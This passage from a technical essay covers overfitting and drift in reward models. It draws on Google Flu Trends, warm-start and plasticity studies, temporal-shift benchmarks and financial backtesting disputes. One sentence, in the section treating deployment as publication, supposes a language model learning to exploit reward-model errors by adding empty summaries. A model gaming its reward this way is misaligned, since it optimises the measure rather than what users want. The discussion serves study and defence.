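| 20 | 0.91 |

The 1,152 points held far less information than the same number of independent points would have, because flu in one week is much like flu the week before and regions tend to have their outbreaks in the same season. If the points had been independent, luck would have been a minor problem.

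Shared seasonal patterns, as well as chance, made some search terms match the flu figures. Searches for high-school basketball followed the figures closely because both peak in winter. Google's developers removed such terms by hand, but they evidently didn't remove enough of the seasonal signal. In 2009 a new strain, H1N1, spread outside the usual flu season, and Google Flu Trends missed it completely.

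This is overfitting to a regime, because the link between winter and flu was real and held throughout the training data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes the equivalent in reward models, which can lower their Bradley-Terry loss by relying on a spurious attribute of the answers. Length, for example, can predict the labels well, as winter predicted flu, until labellers see long answers that are bad.

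Google revised the system in 2009, but the new version later failed in the other direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. Lazer, who examined the failure with three colleagues, estimates that it overshot by 130% at the peak of the 2012–13 season.

### Separating overfitting from drift

By that time, Google had changed the search engine that produced the data. It reported in June 2011 that it had started to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms such as a cough. Someone who searched for "flu" might now click on a suggested search for flu treatments. Google Flu Trends was built on a fixed relationship between searches and illness, so the extra searches would raise its estimates of flu.

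Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, tracked the system's errors closely. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google never published the 45 terms it used and outsiders had to use a public tool to find similar ones. Alarming news coverage, the usual explanation at the time, may have contributed by causing a surge in searches, but it can't easily explain errors that lasted more than two years, and the 2009 version had handled earlier media panics.

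Overfitting tends to show up as soon as a model is used in new conditions, while drift damages a model that used to work. The miss in 2009 looks like overfitting and the later overestimates look more like drift, though poorly chosen search terms would also make the model more vulnerable to changes in the search engine. A developer can test this by refitting the model on recent data and checking its predictions for the following weeks. If the errors disappear, drift was probably the cause, but if the refitted model matches the recent data and then fails again, it is probably overfitting.

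The errors were also partly predictable from the previous week's error and the time of year, so a simple statistical correction could have removed much of the error. The table compares the average size of the errors, in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 |
| All of these, plus Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

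Old CDC figures alone were more accurate than the search data, but adding the search data cut their error by another quarter. The searches contained useful information, which Google lost by not recalibrating the model. In *Twitter*, a later reply, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed that such problems are not inherent in big data projects.

Like Google, a company that trains on its own users' feedback keeps changing the product that generates its data. If a chatbot starts suggesting follow-up questions, the mix of prompts will change even if nobody's preferences do. Google could check its estimates against official figures within weeks, but no agency publishes what people really prefer. The nearest substitute is to collect fresh labels on a fixed set of response pairs.

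Reward models are at less risk than Google's model of picking features that fit the data only by chance. Google had about 43,000 candidate terms for every data point, while a reward model with 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs has less than one feature per pair. That ratio is still high enough for noise alone to produce the wide range of eigenvalues described in the previous section.

### Starting from yesterday's network

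When new labels arrive, a developer can keep training the existing reward model (a warm start) or train a new one from scratch on all the data. The warm start is faster, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it often produces a worse network than training from scratch, even when the old and new data agree.

The researchers randomly split each set of labelled images into two halves. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on both halves. They trained another on both halves from the start. The table shows the networks' accuracy on held-out images after training with the Adam method.

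| Network and data | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both networks fitted the training data equally well, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. The data had not drifted, because both halves came from the same source. Logistic regression was barely affected, since its loss has a single lowest point that training can reach from any starting point. A deep network has many solutions that fit the training data, and its starting point affects which one training finds.

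Even a few passes over the first half of the data hurt performance. Larger learning rates or smaller batches sometimes closed the gap, but only when the network lost most of its earlier training and took about as long to train as one trained from scratch.

Ash and Adams attribute part of the problem to unequal gradients. A network that already fits the old examples gets almost no gradient from them, so the new examples dominate training. Their method, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before training resumes. In a simple three-layer network without constant terms, shrinking with λ = 0.6 multiplies every output by 0.6³, or 0.216. For a reward model of this kind, a margin of 5 would become 1.08. The ranking stays the same, but the size of the gradient from a correctly ranked pair rises from 0.007 to 0.25, so old pairs influence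 training again. In a test that added 1,000 images at a time, shrink and perturb was as accurate as retraining from scratch and much faster.

The experiments used small image classifiers without common refinements such as training on randomly altered copies of the images. Warm starts helped when new data was scarce, as preference labels often are. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so a "fresh start" means going back to that model, not to random weights. Anthropic trained a new reward model on all its comparisons at each update, which avoids the problem but takes more computing.

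Warm starts can also give old labels extra influence. Suppose a developer collects an equal batch of labels each week for 14 weeks, and each week trains the same reward model further with one pass over all the data so far. Labels from the first week get 14 passes and those from the last week get one. Labels from the first seven weeks make up half of the data but get 73% of the passes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar cause of primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience. Reinforcement learning systems often store past experience and train on random samples of it, so the earliest experience gets used most.

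### When early data leaves a lasting mark

In the warm-start experiments, the early data was incomplete but otherwise sound. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of data that changes during training and then stops changing. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes, altering the data only during the first 1,000 and using all the images with correct labels for the rest.

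| First 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random wrong labels, redrawn each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images at first, gradually increased | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Wrong labels did more lasting damage when they stayed the same on every pass through the data, perhaps because the network could memorize them. But the worst result came from the data set that grew, even though all its labels were correct. A developer can therefore harm a network just by training it too long on a small early batch.

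Igl and colleagues suggest that networks reuse old features that are good enough instead of learning better ones. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on clean data, and measured how well the first-stage features worked on the clean task. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little harm, because the network replaced them. Features that supported about 60% markedly lowered final accuracy. By this logic, a slightly outdated reward model might be a worse starting point than a useless one, though nobody appears to have tested that.

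Training a new network to copy the old one's predictions on the training images repaired the damage. The old network was right about 99.8% of those images, so the new one was in effect training from scratch on nearly perfect labels. Copying is more useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent can't easily start again because it needs data from its current behaviour. Repeatedly copying agents into new networks improved their scores on unfamiliar levels of several simple games.

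Over a long series of changes, a network can lose much of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. On early tasks the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

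In another test, they added five kinds of image at a time until there were 100. Continuing to train the same network at first gave better results than training a new one from scratch, but it fell behind after 40 kinds, and its accuracy was 5% lower by the end. They saw similar failures in a simulated walking robot trained with PPO, an algorithm developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Even when nothing in the robot's surroundings changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

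Many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost any input. Penalizing large weights helped, as did shrinking the weights and adding random noise to them ("shrink and perturb"). Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values worked best. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) also recommends periodic resets, but notes that after a change it is unclear which old weights or data are worth keeping.

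Severe loss of plasticity seems unlikely in a reward model updated a dozen times, since that is far fewer than 2,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues say a systematic study on large language models would cost too much. In the closest recent evidence, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trained on problems with checkable answers stay close to their pretrained starting point, improve mostly on problems they already handle well and make slow progress on hard ones. Long training on hard problems helped with those but could make the model forget easier ones.

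In a small controlled version of this experiment, they pretrained a network on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The network could eventually classify a smaller share of test images correctly within several attempts, whichever digits the reinforcement learning favoured. This decline didn't occur in networks that weren't pretrained. These results are about policies, but a reward model also inherits its features from pretraining. If those features poorly represent a quality that has become important, a modest batch of new labels may not be enough to change them.

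### Methods built for change against ordinary training

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 training approaches on real, dated data that shifts over time, training on earlier years and testing on later ones. Ordinary training pools all the past data and ignores the dates. The table shows its accuracy on held-out data from the training years and on later years, followed by the best result any method achieved on the later years.

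| Task | Training years | Later years | Best method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% (weight averaging) |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% (ordinary training) |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 66.4% (EWC) |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 78.0% (CORAL-T) |
| News category from headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 71.2% (mixup) |
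| Research field from paper titles | 53.8% | 45.9% | 50.4% (EWC) |

For hospital deaths, the figure is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. EWC trains on the years in order and penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. CORAL-T makes the features from different periods statistically similar, and mixup trains on blends of examples.

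Models trained the ordinary way scored an average of 11.5 points lower on later data. Yao and colleagues chose data sets with large drops, so this isn't a typical rate of decay. On five of the six tasks, at least one method beat ordinary training, but no method did so consistently. EWC scored 5 points higher than ordinary training on hospital readmissions and 10 points lower on satellite images. Picking the best of 13 methods after seeing the results also exaggerates the gains. On the yearbook photos and hospital deaths, the gains were smaller than the standard deviation between ordinary training runs.

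The clearest gain was on the paper titles. Simply training on the years in order, with the latest last, achieved 50.3%, nearly the same as EWC. In this task, the right answer for similar inputs had changed. For example, titles about attacks on neural networks used to belong mostly to computer security and later moved towards machine learning. This resembles preference drift, where recent labels should get more weight. On the satellite images, training in order did 10 points worse than pooling. A photograph of a park still shows a park years later, so the old labels remained correct and useful.

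One pair of tasks can't establish a rule, but it fits the contrast between the NS-DPO experiments, where old labels became wrong, and the simulated rounds of Wolf and colleagues, where they stayed right. The benchmark dates from 2022, uses much smaller networks than current reward models and doesn't include a loss that discounts old examples. Its main lesson for reward models is that developers should compare a method for handling drift with ordinary training, using later labels as the test, before adopting it.

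## Financial return prediction with many weak and unstable features

The models in Yao and colleagues' benchmark still did far better than chance on later years. Stock returns are a harder case of the same problem. Any signal is very weak, researchers can choose from thousands of candidate features, and the link between a feature and future returns can change. Traders help change this link, because when they buy shares based on a pattern, they raise the prices and remove the profit.

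Forecasts rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns, according to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026). If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, a forecast that explains 5% of the variation correctly predicts whether a return will be above or below average 57% of the time. One that explains 1% is right 53% of the time, and it takes about 65 years of monthly returns to have an 80% chance of detecting that it works at all. Reward models have an easier task, since even Wu's small one ranked about two thirds of test pairs correctly. But the signal from a slight drift in preferences may be nearly as weak.

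### Searching until something works

A backtest is a simulation of a trading rule on past prices. Suppose a researcher backtests 100 worthless rules, and each gets a test statistic drawn from a standard normal distribution. Any one rule has a 2% chance of scoring above 2, but the best of the 100 scores about 2.5 on average.

| Worthless rules tried | Average best score | Chance that at least one exceeds 2 |
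|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

These figures assume that the rules are independent. A hundred slight variations on one rule would give a lower maximum.

*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes how researchers use this maximum to decide how long a backtest needs to be. Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Over y years, a worthless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of 100 such strategies therefore has a ratio of about 1.1 after five years, which would impress most investors. Lowering that figure to 0.4 takes 39 years of data.

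Developers who tune reward models have the same problem. Suppose a developer tests 100 settings, all with a true accuracy of 70%, on the same 1,000 held-out pairs. If their errors were independent, the winner would appear 3.6 points better than it is. But models tested on the same pairs tend to make the same mistakes, and at a correlation of 0.5 the exaggeration falls to about 2.6 points. That is still larger than the loss Wu measured after swapping 20% of the labels.

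### The probability of backtest overfitting

Holding out the last few years of data helps only once, because a researcher who sees a poor result and tries another rule has started using the test period to choose the rule. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) argue that hold-out tests tend to be unreliable for backtests. They propose evaluating the whole search instead, by measuring the chance that the rule with the best results on one half of the data ranks in the bottom half of all the rules on the other half.

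*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies this to trading strategies discovered with a language model. The calculation has five steps:

1. Record the returns of every rule tried, including the abandoned ones.
2. Cut the history into 16 consecutive blocks.
3. Use eight blocks to select a rule and the other eight to test it. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the rule that did best on the selection half and calculate its rank ω on the test half, where 0 is worst and 1 is best.
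5. Calculate λ = log(ω / (1 − ω)). The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

λ is negative whenever ω is below one half, so the last step counts how often the winner falls into the bottom half. If every rule is worthless, this happens in about half of the splits.

The teaching chapter *Backtesting and Validation* says that Bailey and colleagues recommend rejecting a strategy if its probability of overfitting exceeds 5%. This threshold is hard to meet. Suppose 99 rules are worthless and one scores 3 on average over the full history. The good rule would have the highest score in the half of the history used for selection only about 36% of the time, so the probability of overfitting would be about 32%. To bring that probability below 5%, the rule would need an average score of about 5.5.

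A low probability doesn't prove that a strategy makes money, because the measure only compares the rules with one another. The 12,870 splits also make the estimate look more precise than it is, because they all reuse the same 16 blocks. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for ignoring the resulting correlation between test sets.

With unstable data, a more serious limitation is that the method can pass a rule that has stopped working, because both halves of each split mix early and late blocks. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) counts this mixing as an advantage, because any fall in performance then comes from overfitting and not from differences between periods. But if a rule worked only in the first eight blocks, each half would still contain at least two of those blocks in 99% of the splits, so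 the rule could easily pass. A developer could use this method to check a choice among reward-model settings, keeping all the pairs from one prompt or labeller in the same block, but would still need a time-ordered test to detect drift.

### How published predictors decay

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication dates to separate the effects of overfitting from those of a changed market. They took 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict which stocks would do better, and measured the returns from trading on each one in three periods. The last column of the table below applies their averages to a hypothetical predictor that originally earned 1% a month.

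| Period | Average fall in returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | – | 1.00% a month |
| After that data ends, before publication | 26% | 0.74% a month |
| After publication | 58% | 0.42% a month |

Few traders know about the predictor before publication, so the 26% fall mostly reflects luck and searching in the original study. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on those effects, since anything else that weakened the predictor in those years would add to the fall. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

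Returns also held up better in stocks that are risky or hard to trade. This supports their explanation, because traders would find it hardest to remove a pattern in those stocks. After publication, returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but this is weaker evidence because high returns attract traders and are also more likely to have been due to luck.

The split between the two causes is less certain than the overall decline. In their 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the decline at about 10% before publication, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and about 35% after publication. The part they attributed to trading rose from 25 percentage points in the draft to 32 in the final paper, while their estimate of statistical bias more than doubled.

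A developer could copy this design by treating deployment as publication. Suppose people prefer answers that end with a summary in 60% of the training pairs, in 58% of fresh labels collected before the reward model is used to train anything, and in 53% of labels collected after the new language model is released. At most 2 points of the 7-point drop come from overfitting. The other 5 arose after deployment, perhaps because users tired of summaries or because the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward model by adding empty ones.

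### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

Statisticians usually advise using few parameters when data is scarce. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, claim that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple ones. Kelly also works for AQR, an investment firm. The claim drew an unusually strong response, and Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counts at least six papers that challenged it.

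The model forecasts next month's return on the US stock market from 15 standard predictors, including interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return, using data from 1926 to 2020. It turns the predictors into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features, each a random weighted mix of the 15 predictors passed through a sine or cosine function. A ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, is fitted to these features over the latest 12 months. The strategy invests in proportion to the forecast and repeats the process each month.

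Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, reports an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the largest models. Most of that performance, which had a t-statistic of 2.9, did not come from holding the market. He advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, report the same pattern in every type of investment they tested.

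With 12 features and 12 months of data, exactly one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and those weights are usually extreme. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and the regression uses the one with the smallest weights. Adding features therefore allows smaller weights, which make the forecasts less extreme.

Calmer forecasts can reduce the error even if the model has learned nothing. If no feature predicts returns, and the features are independent with equal variance, the extra error from fitting them is approximately

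σ² / (c − 1),

where σ² is the variance of returns and c, which must exceed 1, is the number of features per observation. The extra error equals the full variance of returns at c = 2, a tenth of it at c = 11 and a thousandth at c = 1,000. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use this result to argue that the largest models improve because their forecasts collapse towards the average past return.

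### The case that the model is only following momentum

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that when features outnumber observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window. The weights depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble the current ones. For a very large number of random features, before some rescaling, the similarity is

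exp(−2 × distance²),

which is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most recent months are nearly always the most similar and get the most weight. Betting that recent returns will continue is called momentum. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months look less similar and the bets shrink. The model therefore follows momentum and trades less in volatile periods, whether or not that has been profitable.

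Nagel built a simple rule that does the same thing. It takes a weighted average of the last 12 returns, with weights declining from 12/78 to 1/78, and divides it by the predictors' recent variance. He compared the two on real data and on two altered versions. In one, he added a random component to returns so that losses tended to follow gains. In the other, he randomly reversed the direction of the unexpected monthly changes in each predictor, which destroyed most of its information about returns but preserved its persistence and volatility. The table shows t-statistics for performance beyond holding the market.

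| Data | 12,000 features | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −1.8 | −4.1 |
| Scrambled predictors | 2.2 | 3.7 |

(The 2.4 is lower than Kelly's 2.9 mainly because Nagel doesn't divide returns by their recent volatility, which can itself make them slightly predictable.)

The large model did almost as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones. When returns tended to reverse, it still followed momentum and lost money. That loss isn't quite statistically significant on its own, but a model that had learned from the data should have stopped following momentum. On real data, controlling for the simple rule removed about two thirds of the large model's excess performance, and the remainder had a t-statistic of 0.9.

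Nagel also calculates how much anyone could learn from 12 months of data. Twelve observations can give information about at most 12 directions in a 12,000-dimensional space. Under the original theory's assumptions, a model with the correct features would reach an annual Sharpe ratio of only 0.017, and only about 0.10 even if returns contained no noise.

Guo and colleagues added an intercept, which the original model lacked, and centred the features. The strategy's returns then had a correlation of 0.86 with those of an even simpler strategy based on the plain average of the last 12 months, and 0.97 when they used the penalty that the original paper favoured. They also replaced the predictors with blocks from randomly chosen other periods. The Sharpe ratio with the real predictors was at only the 33rd percentile of the results with random blocks. Results were similar with training windows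 of 60 and 120 months.

### The replies and what remains in dispute

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method shrinks the weights. According to Nagel, they ran their own placebo test, in which artificial predictors did not reproduce the strategy's success. He answers that these predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer reduce its bets in volatile periods.

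Nagel also cites Buncic's finding that larger models lose their advantage if researchers average the forecasts from many random draws of the features before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud respond that an average of many small models is effectively a complex model. That seems fair, but it means the number of features in any one model matters less than the headline claim implies.

The critics have the stronger case on the 12-month result, because a rule with no fitted weights does at least as well and scrambling the predictors barely affects the result. But they haven't shown that large models are generally a mistake. Nagel himself expects a suitably shrunk large model to beat an arbitrarily small one if it has enough data. He points to a related model of individual stocks that does better with 360 months of training data than with 12, as it should if it is learning from the data.

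Reward models usually have more preference pairs than last-layer features, and pretraining gives them better features than random ones. The risk of a poor fit is greatest when the number of features is close to the number of observations. A developer who refits 4,096 weights on about 4,100 new labels, using least squares without a penalty, would be close to this worst case.

Nagel's reversal test would also work on reward models. A developer could alter the labels so that people appear to prefer shorter answers, then retrain. If the new model still scores longer answers higher, its length bias came from something other than the labels. Wu's models trained on random labels still scored long answers higher, which suggests that this can happen.

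### Walk-forward testing

Walk-forward testing is the financial equivalent of repeatedly testing a reward model on newer labels as the training window moves forward. A further lesson from the dispute over complexity is that developers also have to choose the model's settings without using later data.

Guo and colleagues object that the original paper's preferred penalty came from results on the full sample, which no investor could have known in advance. They instead train the model on the first 11 months of each window, pick the penalty that best predicts the twelfth, refit on all 12 and forecast the next month. This procedure selected the largest available penalty 48% of the time, reducing those forecasts to the historical average.

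For preference data, this means choosing the discount rate, the assumed flip rate and the number of training passes using only earlier batches. This takes few resources and should be the default, but it tests each period only once, in one order. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) instead divides the data into 10 parts and holds out eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 simulated histories. But many of those splits train on later data to predict earlier data, so they can't show how well a model will perform after the next change.

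### Gaps between training and test data

Financial forecasts often cover several weeks, which can leak information between training and test data. If a training example from 20 March uses the next month's return as its target, that target depends on April prices. A test that starts on 1 April would include prices the model has already seen. Researchers address this by purging training examples that overlap the test period and adding an embargo, which is an extra gap between the training and test data. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* sets both to 21 days, about one month of trading.

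A preference label is complete as soon as someone makes it, so a gap in time between training and test data matters less. Leaks are more likely to come from shared prompts, answers and labellers. If a labeller ranks answer A above B and B above C, and the A–B and B–C pairs are in the training data, the model can infer the result for A–C without learning anything general about quality. Developers should therefore keep all the pairs from a prompt on the same side of the split. They should do the same with all the pairs from a labeller if they want to know how well the model predicts the preferences of new people.

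A time gap between training and test labels is still useful for imitating deployment. If a reward model goes into use six weeks after its last training label, testing it on labels from the next day understates how outdated it will be.

### Heavy shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls estimated weights towards a default, usually zero. Guo and colleagues measure what is left with the effective degrees of freedom,

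1 + Σ v / (v + z),

where v is the variance of the features along each principal direction and z is the strength of the penalty. With three directions of variance 10, 1 and 0.1 and a penalty of 1, the result is 2.5, so the regression has about as much freedom as an ordinary one with 2.5 parameters. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty inside each 12-month window, the median for their 12,000 features was also about 2.5.

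Such extreme shrinkage would be a mistake for a whole reward model, because preference labels contain much more signal than monthly returns. It would also remove low-variance features first, including rare ones that people care about a lot.

Shrinkage makes more sense for updates, where new estimates can be shrunk toward the old weights. Suppose the estimated weight on length rises by 0.30 in a small new batch, with a standard error of 0.20, while real changes between batches have typically been about 0.10. The best estimate keeps 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²), or one fifth, of the apparent change, so the developer should raise the weight by only 0.06. This reduces the effect of noise, but it responds too slowly when new instructions suddenly reverse a preference. A developer who knows about such a change should allow a larger update to the affected weights.

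### Scoring by era

An average over a long history can hide the fact that a strategy stopped working. Guo and colleagues split their results at 1975, following earlier research. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Full period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
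| 12,000 features, penalty chosen in each window | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Every timing strategy beat the market in the first era and lost to it in the second. Nagel likewise finds that almost all of the large model's gains came before the 1970s.

Scoring by era requires only dates, so it is one of the easiest of these methods to adopt for preference data. Because later batches often contain harder pairs, developers should compare the reward model in each era with a simple baseline, such as always choosing the longer answer. They should also set the era boundaries in advance, for example at known changes of guidelines or vendor, because trying every possible boundary and reporting the one with the most dramatic result can produce false discoveries.

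### What prices can check and labels can't

An investor who forecasts March's return can check it at the end of March against the actual return, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast. A new preference label is another person's judgement, and that person may share the earlier labellers' biases. If every batch of labellers favours confident wrong answers, a reward model that has learned to do the same will pass walk-forward tests, however long the gap between training and test data, and score well in every era. Developers can get a more independent check for some tasks, for instance by running code or verifying a calculation, but not for tone or level of detail.

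Testing a strategy against market prices is slow, though. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.4 needs about 25 years of returns before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. Investors also cannot rerun past markets, whereas a reward model developer can buy thousands of new labels in a week and ask people to judge old pairs again under the same instructions.
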